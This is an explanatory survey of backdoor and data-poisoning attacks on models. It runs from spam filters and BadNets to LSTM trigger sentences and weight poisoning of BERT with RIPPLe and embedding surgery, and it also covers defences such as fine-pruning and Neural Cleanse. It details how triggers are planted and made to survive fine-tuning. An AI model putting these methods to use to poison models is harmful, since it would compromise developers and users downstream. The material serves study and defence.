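# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on language models, from small classifiers to large pretrained models

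## What a backdoor is and how it is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a language model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The attacker chooses the behaviour, which might be giving a wrong label, writing gibberish or running a command. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. Many attackers plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Others use weight poisoning, which means altering a model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) before other people download and use it.

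Poisoning is older than backdoors. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces poisoning to work on software that generates computer worm signatures in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. The first backdoor poisoning attack followed in 2017, on an image classifier. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to give the new label to any image with the patch. Work on text classifiers began around the same time.

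### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative, using 25,000 labelled reviews, half of each kind. An attacker who can tamper with the training data picks a rare word that appears in none of the reviews, inserts it into 250 of the negative ones and relabels them as positive. After training, the classifier labels a negative review as positive if it contains the word. The word is the trigger, "positive" is the target label, which the attacker wants for every input with the trigger, and the payload is the act of giving that label whatever the review says.

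The training itself is ordinary. It adjusts the parameters to shrink the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the poisoned version as a sum of two losses:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_c} L(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i) \;+\; \sum_{(x_j^*,y_t)\in D_p} L(f(x_j^*;\theta),\,y_t)\right]$$

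Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ for the text $x$. $D_c$ holds the clean reviews with their true labels $y_i$, and $D_p$ holds the poisoned ones, where $x_j^*$ is a review with the trigger inserted and $y_t$ is the target label. The first sum keeps the classifier accurate on clean reviews. The second becomes small only if the classifier outputs "positive" whenever the trigger word is present. Since the word occurs in no clean review, learning this rule barely raises the first sum. Because the word is rare, ordinary users will also hardly ever activate the backdoor by accident.

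Someone reading the 250 reviews might notice scathing ones labeled "positive". In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this by adding the trigger only to reviews that are already positive, so every label is correct. NIST considers clean-label attacks the more realistic threat because they don't assume control over the labels, but they typically need more poisoned examples.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and post-training

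The company could train its classifier from scratch on the 25,000 reviews, but since 2018 it would more likely start from a model somebody else has pretrained. Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most computation. It trains the model on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained a network on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of these, and trained the network to recover them from the text on both sides.

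BERT is an encoder, a model that turns each token of a text into a vector, a list of numbers representing that token in its context. For classification, a special marker goes at the front of every input, and the marker's final vector represents the whole text. The user adds one small layer that converts this vector into a score for each label, then trains both the new layer and BERT's existing parameters on labelled examples. A few thousand examples are typically enough, according to the textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In the film classifier, the trigger therefore has to push a single vector to the "positive" side of the added layer. This is difficult for an attacker who poisons BERT before its release, because the added layer does not exist yet and fine-tuning will change all of BERT's parameters.

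Most models that write text are decoders, which are pretrained to predict the next token and give each token access only to the tokens on its left. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared encoders and decoders built with the same data and training recipe, and found the encoders better at classification and retrieval and the decoders better at generation. For backdoors, the two differ mostly in the payload. A backdoored classifier can only output one of a few labels, while a decoder can produce any text, including a command that other software then runs. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this wide range of possible answers may also make a backdoor harder to plant, because the model learns the link between trigger and target less easily.

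A decoder that has only been pretrained continues text and is not yet very good at answering requests. Post-training covers the later stages that turn it into an assistant or an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the whole sequence for a family of open models in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then trained on long documents. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well, for instance by passing a program's check.

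Poison can enter at any of these stages, and every later stage may weaken or remove the backdoor. Persistence is the degree to which a backdoor survives later training on clean data. A high success rate right after poisoning is of little use to an attacker who poisons an early stage if the backdoor doesn't persist.

### What the attacker can reach

At minimum, an attacker controls some of the training data. An attacker with only this access writes or edits examples, may never see the model, and relies on the developer's training to implant the backdoor. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, where an attacker can publish. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the practicality of this route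 has been studied less.

An attacker has more control when distributing model weights. The attacker downloads a public model, changes its parameters and offers the result to others. The attacker can test the backdoor thoroughly before release but can't control what the victim does with the model afterward. According to Cheng and colleagues, the attacker usually knows the model's architecture and intended task but not the victim's data or fine-tuning method, and so has to try the attack on a substitute dataset.

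An attacker is in the strongest position when they control the whole training process, as a firm that trains models for customers does and an insider at a developer might. They can choose the data, rewrite the loss function and alter the code. Cheng and colleagues find that attacks perform best in this setting, so comparisons between papers need care. A near-perfect result from an attacker who ran the entire training is weak evidence of what an outsider could do with a few hundred reviews. The common labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" don't reliably show how much control an attacker had, because NIST uses them to describe what the attacker knows, while Cheng and colleagues use them partly to describe what the attacker can access.

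The film-review attacker needs access to training, but somebody must also put the rare word into a review once the classifier is in use. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This description fits rare-word triggers well, but fits less well when the trigger is a common phrase or a situation that will occur without the attacker's help.

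### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

An attacker who only wanted to ruin the film classifier could flip labels at random across thousands of reviews. This is untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Developers can usually detect it from their standard performance figures because overall accuracy drops. A backdoor leaves those figures almost unchanged because an ordinary test set does not contain the trigger. Targeted poisoning is also hard to notice, but it needs no trigger. It changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker chose beforehand, such as three particular reviews.

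In an adversarial example attack, the weights stay fixed and the attacker searches for an input that the model gets wrong, for instance by swapping synonyms in a negative review until the model classifies it as positive. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and then changes the weights so that the model responds to it. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because researchers have found, by searching, fixed strings that nobody planted but that make a chatbot comply with almost any request they are added to. A defender who finds such a string in a downloaded model has found a weakness but still does not know whether someone planted it.

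Prompt injection also does not change the model's weights. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them because instructions and data reach it through the same channel. NIST separates direct injection, by the person using the system, from indirect injection, where a third party hides the instructions in a web page or document that the system later retrieves. Giving the same input to a clean copy of the model can help distinguish injection from a backdoor, because injected instructions may well still work there, while a backdoor's trigger has no planted behaviour to set off. An attacker can also combine the two methods by delivering a trigger to an agent through a web page.

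### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a backdoor by two main numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the payload}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

The attacker wants both to be high, but the success rate depends on which inputs are counted. For example, suppose a classifier with no backdoor is right on 90% of 500 positive and 500 negative test reviews. If the rare word is inserted into all 1,000 and has no effect, the classifier still labels 450 positive reviews and 50 negative ones as positive, an apparent success rate of 50%. The label flip rate, which some early papers report, avoids this problem because, as Cheng and colleagues define it, it counts only inputs from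 outside the target class. The clean classifier's label flip rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%, which is its error rate on negative reviews. A poisoned classifier that labels 480 of the same 500 as positive has a label flip rate of 96%. Zhao and colleagues treat the two measures as equivalent, so readers have to check which inputs each paper counted.

When a model generates text, evaluators also need a way to decide whether the payload appeared. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) studies a backdoor meant to unlock harmful requests and counts any response other than a refusal as a success. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model abusive or make it refuse for no valid reason, and uses a strong language model as a judge that answers yes or no. For a gibberish payload, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly how improbable the tokens of a text are,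 and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. For a different payload, they also reported near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a similar-looking but wrong trigger. This matters because users may accidentally activate a backdoor that responds to similar triggers.

### Poisoning rate and poison count

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and the poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents. In the film example, the count is 250 and the rate is 250 / 25,000, or 1%. On a small dataset, either number gives a fair idea of the attacker's effort.

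Put 250 poisoned documents into the pretraining text of Olmo 3 instead, and the two come apart. Assume 1,680 tokens per document, the average in an experiment by Souly and colleagues that also used 250:

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{5.9\text{ trillion}} \approx 0.000007\%$$

That is about one token in 14 million. To keep the rate at 1%, the attacker would have to supply 59 billion tokens, or about 35 million documents of the same length. The size of a web-scale corpus therefore protects large models if an attack needs a fixed rate of poisoned data, but not if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough.

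### Why few users can train again from scratch

Fine-tuning BERT takes an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised processor, for any result in the paper by Devlin and colleagues. Pretraining it took around four days on such hardware, according to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021). The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, occupied 1,024 H100 processors for about 56 days, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. They also cite $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a larger Chinese model. Sums like these leave out development, which accounted for 82.2% of all processor hours for Olmo 3, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Small models cost far less. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for about $35,000 each, on less than a tenth as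 much text as Olmo 3.

Retraining takes the original data as well as money, and many developers who release their weights don't release the data. A company that downloads a typical open-weight model therefore can't remove the poisoned data and retrain. Ettinger and colleagues did publish their data, which is unusual.

This deprives the defender of the most thorough repair. The owner of the film classifier can look for the 250 poisoned reviews, delete them and train a clean model with little effort. Cheng and colleagues rate this kind of filtering and retraining as more effective than screening suspicious inputs, though more complex. Most defenders of a large pretrained model can only fine-tune it further, adjust parts of it or monitor its inputs and outputs, and the backdoor may survive all of these measures.

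An outside attacker also cannot afford to pretrain a large model just to plant a backdoor in it, or to test a poisoning attack at full scale. The attacker must instead get text into someone else's training corpus or modify finished weights at low cost. Zhao and colleagues describe a trend towards attacks that train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the original model stays frozen, and towards attacks that need no training at all. But an attack can spread further, because many products are built on a small number of pretrained models. One poisoned base model can pass its backdoor to all the products built on it, and very few of their makers could afford to build a replacement.

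## Small classifiers trained from scratch

Before deep learning, most poisoning attacks tried to make a classifier useless. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past email. Their attacker could only send messages, which the victim would label as spam and train on. Each message contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. With 101 of these messages in a training set of 10,000, it misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing from keeping it. But the messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. In *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis* (2014), Newell, Potharaju and colleagues lowered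 the accuracy of sentiment classifiers in a similar way, on two Twitter datasets and one Android dataset.

These attacks had no trigger, but the SpamBayes formula already suggests how one could work. The filter gives each word $w$ a raw spam score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{p_w}{p_w + q_w}$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of spam emails that contain the word, and $q_w$ is the share of legitimate emails that do. A word that occurs only in spam has $q_w = 0$ and gets the maximum score of 1. Because a few emails are thin evidence, the filter then mixes this score with a prior guess $x$ of strength $s$:

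$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training emails that contain the word. With $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, ten spam emails containing an otherwise unused word raise its score to about 0.95, whether the training set holds a thousand emails or a million. The score of such a word therefore depends on the number of poisoned emails rather than the poisoning rate. An attacker who could get emails labelled as legitimate could lower the scores of chosen words in the same way to let spam through.

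### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The customer chooses the network's architecture, supplies the training images and accepts the trained parameters if the model is accurate enough on held-out images. The trainer can add images, change labels, alter the training settings or set parameters by hand. A trainer who could also change the architecture might attach a second network to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether the customer's own network could learn both to classify images and to detect the trigger.

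They started with handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images and stamped each copy with a bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in a corner that was dark in every original. Then they gave the copies new labels and added them to the training set. Training on the enlarged set minimises the same sum as in the film-review example, the clean loss plus the loss on triggered inputs, except that the fixed target label $y_t$ becomes $l(x)$, a label that can depend on the image $x$. The originals stay in the training set, so the same digit appears with two different labels, and only the stamp distinguishes the two versions.

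In one version, the attacker wanted a particular digit to be read as another. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of stamped images in each case. In another version, the attacker wanted each stamped digit to be read as the next one up, so the network still had to recognise the original digit. It gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained without stamped images. The attack worked when stamped images made up 10% of the training set, a large share by later standards.

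The second test used photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Each of three stickers made the model classify over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on images without a sticker was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean model. With one sticker, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful customer might have noticed. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

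Their transfer test is the earliest evidence in this report on whether a backdoor survives retraining. A user downloads a backdoored model trained on American signs and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and retrains only the final three layers on clean Swedish images. The adapted model correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A model adapted from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the trigger's effect on a clean model explains only a small part of the drop.

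Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 before release, which lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1% but also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract seems to refer to this strengthened version.

This is a fairly easy test for the attacker. The user never retrained the layers that detected the trigger, and the backdoor that survived could only lower accuracy, since the attacker could not choose a Swedish label. Fine-tuning usually updates all of BERT's parameters, and a backdoor that survived this was not shown until 2020. Still, attackers had a realistic way to reach victims. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of pretrained image models, and found 22 entries with no checksum for verifying the download.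 Another entry had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.

### An attacker with a few images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker with far less control, perhaps an insider on a data collection team, who could add a few images to the training set but didn't know the model and couldn't see the other images. The attacker's goal was to make a face recognition system, using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, mistake other faces for one chosen person.

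Five slightly noisy copies of a single photo, labelled as the target person, were enough to make the system accept that photo and new noisy copies of it as the target every time, in all ten runs. A backdoor for anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses required more poisoned images. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 images gave a success rate of about 90%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The attacker could fade the sunglasses to 20% opacity in the poisoned images, where a person would hardly notice them, and use them at full opacity during the attack. Thin black frames worked much less well when faded and needed about ten times as many images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the association is easier to learn with the sunglasses because they change a larger area of the face.

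Poisoning 57 of 600,000 images is a rate of about 0.01%, but this understates the network's exposure to poison. Each training pass drew the same number of images for every person. The average person had about 470 images, so for an average target, the 57 would be roughly a tenth of the images with that label.

Chen and colleagues also tried some simple defences. Counting the images per label didn't help, because the counts were already very uneven. Discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones.

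### A trigger sentence in film reviews

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) brought this kind of attack to text classification. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text word by word and carries a memory forward, and learned gates control what it discards, adds and passes on. Dai and Chen used ready-made word vectors but trained the rest of the network from scratch on 10,000 IMDB film reviews, half positive and half negative.

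The attacker has some of these reviews but knows nothing about the model. The trigger is an ordinary, neutral sentence about going to see a film. The attacker inserts it at a random place in some negative reviews, often in the middle of another sentence, and relabels them as positive. Random placement teaches the model to respond to the trigger anywhere, so the attacker can later put it where it reads naturally. The poisoned reviews look odd, so anyone who read the training data could find them.

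Dai and Chen tried triggers of three lengths and tested each on 300 reviews, averaging over five runs. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Poison count (rate) | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 300 (3%) | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 400 (4%) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
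| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 84.4%, compared with 84.5% without poisoning. The paper's headline result, about 95% success at a 1% poisoning rate, holds only for the longest trigger. Dai and Chen also don't give a baseline for judging the lowest success rates. A clean model that misclassifies 15.5% of reviews probably labels about that share of negative reviews positive even without the trigger. They also did not test whether a similar sentence, or part of the trigger, would activate the backdoor, which matters when the trigger is something a real reviewer might write.

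### Why the shortcut is easy to learn

At first, a poisoned review produces a large loss, because its words are negative but its label is positive. The simplest way to reduce this loss is to associate the trigger with the positive label. All the poisoned reviews share the trigger, so their parameter updates reinforce this association, and no clean review pairs the trigger with a negative label. The model could instead memorise each poisoned review separately, or treat words like "boring" as praise, but the latter would increase the loss on thousands of clean negative reviews. An LSTM also uses the same weights at every word, so what it learns about the trigger in one position carries over to others.

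This also fits the effect of trigger size. A longer trigger sentence, like a larger pair of glasses, gives the network more to recognise. A larger trigger helped when there were few poisoned examples, but made little difference once the model had trained on 200 or 300 of them.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) argue in *Fine-Pruning* that a successful backdoor implies the network has spare capacity. They confirmed in face and speech models that triggers activate neurons that clean inputs leave dormant. But they also built an attack that puts the normal behaviour and the backdoor in the same neurons, so a backdoor doesn't require separate ones.

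### Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse

Fine-pruning removes a model's spare capacity before fine-tuning it on clean data. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, records how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy starts to fall. Fine-tuning alone often fails because a neuron that stays at zero on every clean input receives no updates, so the backdoor remains. On a speech recogniser, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%, while fine-pruning cut it to 2%. On traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success, the attack success rate was 92% after fine-tuning and 29% after fine-pruning. Pruning alone did little against the attack that puts the backdoor in neurons also used for clean inputs, but fine-tuning could update those neurons because clean inputs activated them.

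The defender needs clean data and the resources for some training. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the image network that Liu and colleagues used for speech, took less than an hour, compared with more than six days for training it from scratch.

Neural Cleanse tries to find the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a backdoor as a shortcut into the target label: a small change, the trigger, moves any input there, whereas reaching other labels takes a larger change. For each label $y_t$, the defender therefore searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images to that label:

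$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The pattern $\Delta$ holds the patch's colours, and the mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 that sets how far the patch replaces the original image. The first term favours patches that produce the label, and the second penalises large patches. After finding a patch for every label, the defender measures how far each patch's size is from the median size and divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median distance. The defender flags a patch if it is smaller than the median and this ratio is above 2.

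All six backdoored image models scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2, though in one face model the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. Wang and colleagues then stamped the recovered patch on some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each backdoored model for one more pass. This cut the backdoors' success rates from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Further training on clean images alone left the success rates of the four BadNets-style backdoors above 93%. Even on images, the search missed triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a traffic-sign model with 32 by 32 inputs, and it became unreliable when more than 8 of that model's 43 labels had backdoors.

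### What fails for text

Neural Cleanse is slow when a model has many labels and cannot flag a backdoor when it has only two. It runs a search for each label, which took 5.2 hours for a face model with 1,283 labels. A model that writes text has no short list of outputs to search. In a sentiment classifier with two labels, the median patch size lies halfway between the two sizes. Both are equally far from it, so both score $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$ and neither can reach the threshold of 2, however obvious the backdoor is.

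The search also needs a trigger that it can adjust gradually. It can make a pixel slightly brighter and use the loss to check whether this helped, but there are no intermediate steps between two words. A defender could search among word vectors instead, but the result might not correspond to any real word. Trying every word sequence is impractical because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about $3 \times 10^{21}$ sequences of five. A mask with fixed positions also does not suit a trigger sentence that can appear anywhere in the text. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, found that existing methods of this kind missed triggers that are not patches, such as a change in an image's style. A writing style poses a similar problem in text.

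Fine-pruning works without finding the trigger, but it relies on neurons that stay at zero on clean inputs. Such neurons are common in the convolutional networks that Liu and colleagues tested. An LSTM's outputs vary between −1 and 1 and are rarely exactly zero, so it is less clear which neurons to remove. Liu and colleagues say they cannot be sure the defence works on LSTMs.

A company that distrusts its training reviews can get clean data by labelling a few hundred new ones by hand. Retraining a small LSTM on 10,000 reviews also takes little compute, so some defences filter the training data and retrain the model. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, did this by grouping training examples by the activations they produce in the network, and tested the method on text and images. *Mitigating backdoor attacks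 in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) uses changes inside the LSTM to identify likely trigger words and discards the examples that contain them. Both methods need the original training data but not a trusted dataset.

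## A BERT backdoor that survives fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a backdoor in BERT can still produce the attacker's chosen label after fine-tuning of all the model's parameters. The traffic-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues had not done this.

The attacker publishes poisoned weights, perhaps as a mirror of the official BERT or as a version specialised for some field. The attacker knows the victim's task but not training settings such as the learning rate and optimiser. In the easier case, the attacker also has the victim's dataset, which is realistic if that dataset is public. In the harder case, the attacker has only a proxy dataset for the same task in another domain, such as product reviews instead of film reviews.

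### Two nested optimisations

An attacker who poisons a finished classifier only has to make the poison loss small in the weights they hand over. Here it has to be small in weights that the victim will produce later. Write $L_P$ for the poison loss, which is low when the model gives triggered texts the target label, $L_{FT}$ for the victim's loss on clean data, and $FT(\theta)$ for the weights that result when the victim fine-tunes from $\theta$. The attacker wants

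$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_P\big(FT(\theta)\big)$$

Fine-tuning itself minimises $L_{FT}$, so the attacker's optimisation problem contains another one. The fine-tuned model must also do about as well on clean text as one fine-tuned from unpoisoned weights, or the victim will look for a better model to download.

Solving this directly would require a full fine-tuning run to evaluate each candidate $\theta$. A simpler approach is to ignore the victim's fine-tuning, train BERT on poisoned data until $L_P$ is small, and release it. Kurita and colleagues use this plain poisoning as their baseline. But fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor, and the poisoned training may damage what BERT learned in pretraining, which lowers clean accuracy later.

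Both problems arise when the two losses pull the weights in different directions. Suppose the victim takes one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, so that $\theta$ becomes $\theta - \eta\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)$. For a small step $d$, the poison loss changes by about $\nabla L_P(\theta)\cdot d$, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step. Putting in $d = -\eta\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)$ gives

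$$L_P\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big) - L_P(\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{FT}(\theta) + O(\eta^2)$$

If the dot product of the gradients is positive, the victim's step lowers the poison loss as well and so strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step raises the poison loss. Kurita and colleagues therefore add a penalty that applies only in the negative case:

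$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

Kurita and colleagues call this method RIPPLe, for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. An attacker without the victim's data computes $L_{FT}$ on the proxy dataset. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require the second derivatives of both losses. They treated $\nabla L_{FT}$ as a constant, which removes the second derivatives of $L_{FT}$, and saw no loss of performance in early tests.

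### An example with two parameters

Take a model with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Let the poison loss be $L_P = \tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$, so the backdoor works best when the parameters add up to 2, whichever of them contributes more. Let the victim's loss be $L_{FT} = \tfrac12 a^2$, so clean data pushes $a$ towards 0 and has no effect on $b$. Two sets of weights have the same poison loss but very different prospects, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$:

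| | Weights A: (0.9, 0.9) | Weights B: (0, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Poison loss $L_P$ | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| $\nabla L_P$ | (−0.2, −0.2) | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| $\nabla L_{FT}$ | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dot product | −0.18 | 0 |
| Poison loss plus penalty | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| $L_P$ after one fine-tuning step | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| $L_P$ after complete fine-tuning | 0.605 | 0.020 |

Plain poisoning from (0, 0) changes both parameters equally and passes through A. Fine-tuning then returns $a$ to 0, which removes most of the backdoor. At B, the backdoor depends entirely on the parameter that training on clean data doesn't change. The poison loss is the same at A and B, but adding the penalty makes the total loss lower at B.

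For A, the first-order formula predicts that the poison loss will rise by $0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.018$ after one step, but the true rise is 0.022. The difference is the $O(\eta^2)$ term, which the penalty leaves out. At (1, 1), the poison loss and its gradient are both exactly 0, so the penalty is also 0 and any rise after one step comes entirely from the omitted term. RIPPLe's penalty estimates the effect of only one small step, but a real victim takes thousands, and complete fine-tuning from (1, 1) would move the weights to (0, 1) and raise the poison loss to 0.5.

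### Embedding surgery

In BERT, it's fairly easy to guess which parameters fine-tuning on clean data won't change. The model begins by looking up each token in a table that holds one vector, or embedding, per token. During fine-tuning, a text produces gradients in this table only for the rows of its own tokens. If the trigger is a rare word that the victim's data doesn't contain, its row gets no gradient and keeps the value that the attacker gave it. A common word would make a poor trigger because fine-tuning would change its row.

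Embedding surgery uses this in three steps, which the attacker carries out before running RIPPLe:

1. The attacker picks ten words that signal the target label. A simple classifier that only counts words gives each word a weight, and the attacker adjusts the weights in favour of common words, which are more likely to mean the same thing in the victim's domain. For IMDb reviews the ten included "great", "excellent" and "wonderful".
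2. The attacker fine-tunes a separate BERT on clean data and averages the vectors of these ten words, $v = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} v_i$. Averaging cancels some of what is peculiar to each word and leaves a direction that roughly means "positive".
3. The attacker overwrites the trigger words' rows in the table with $v$.

The trigger's initial vector now resembles those of positive words. The victim's fine-tuning may even help the attack, since it further trains the upper layers to associate vectors like the one for "great" with positive reviews.

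Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, went further by changing only one row of the embedding table. They froze the rest of the model and used gradient descent to find the vector for the trigger word that best produced the target label, rescaling it to its original length after each step. Texts without the trigger don't use that row, so the altered model treats them exactly as before. After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor still flipped between 98.3% and 100% of labels on two film-review datasets.

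### What the attack achieved

Kurita and colleagues attacked the base version of BERT on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), detecting offensive language in social-media posts, and detecting spam in Enron emails. The target labels were "positive", "not toxic" and "not spam". They chose five rare triggers and inserted one per film-review sentence, three per post and thirty per email, in proportion to the average text lengths of about 11, 32 and 328 words. Half of the examples in the poisoned dataset carried triggers. The attacker can use such a high rate because they run the poisoned training alone and nobody inspects it, whereas an outsider could hardly get that rate into somebody else's data.

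The simulated victim then fine-tuned all the weights for three passes over clean data, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 examples. The table shows the label flip rate after fine-tuning, with clean performance in brackets. Clean performance is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for the other tasks. Macro F1 gives both classes equal weight.

| Task and attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with embedding surgery |
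|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, victim's data | 100% (91.5) | 100% (93.1) | 100% (92.3) |
| Sentiment, IMDb proxy | 14.5% (83.1) | 99.8% (92.7) | 100% (92.2) |
| Sentiment, Yelp proxy | 100% (90.8) | 100% (92.4) | 100% (92.3) |
| Sentiment, Amazon proxy | 100% (91.4) | 100% (92.2) | 100% (92.4) |
| Toxicity, victim's data | 99.2% (78.3) | 100% (79.3) | 100% (79.3) |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw proxy | 74.2% (81.2) | 80.4% (79.4) | 96.7% (80.7) |
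| Toxicity, Twitter proxy | 79.5% (77.3) | 87.1% (79.7) | 100% (80.9) |
| Spam, victim's data | 97.1% (41.0) | 0.4% (98.8) | 57.8% (98.8) |
| Spam, Lingspam proxy | 97.3% (41.0) | 24.5% (68.1) | 60.5% (68.8) |

An unpoisoned BERT flipped 4.2%, 7.3% and 0.4% of labels on the three tasks and scored 92.9, 80.2 and 99.0 on clean text.

With the IMDb proxy, plain poisoning flipped 14.5% of labels and RIPPLe flipped 99.8%, which is the most striking comparison but also the least typical. With the other two sentiment proxies, plain poisoning already reached 100%, and RIPPLe's only advantage was one or two points of clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues repeated the IMDb test with somewhat different settings, plain poisoning flipped 94.2% and the full method 99.5%. They also tested the reverse case, where the attacker had the short SST-2 sentences and the victim fine-tuned on full-length IMDb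 reviews. Plain poisoning then flipped only 34.6% and the full method 98.2%, though clean accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 88.6%. So the penalty and the surgery can matter a great deal, but a rare trigger and a heavily poisoned dataset are often enough.

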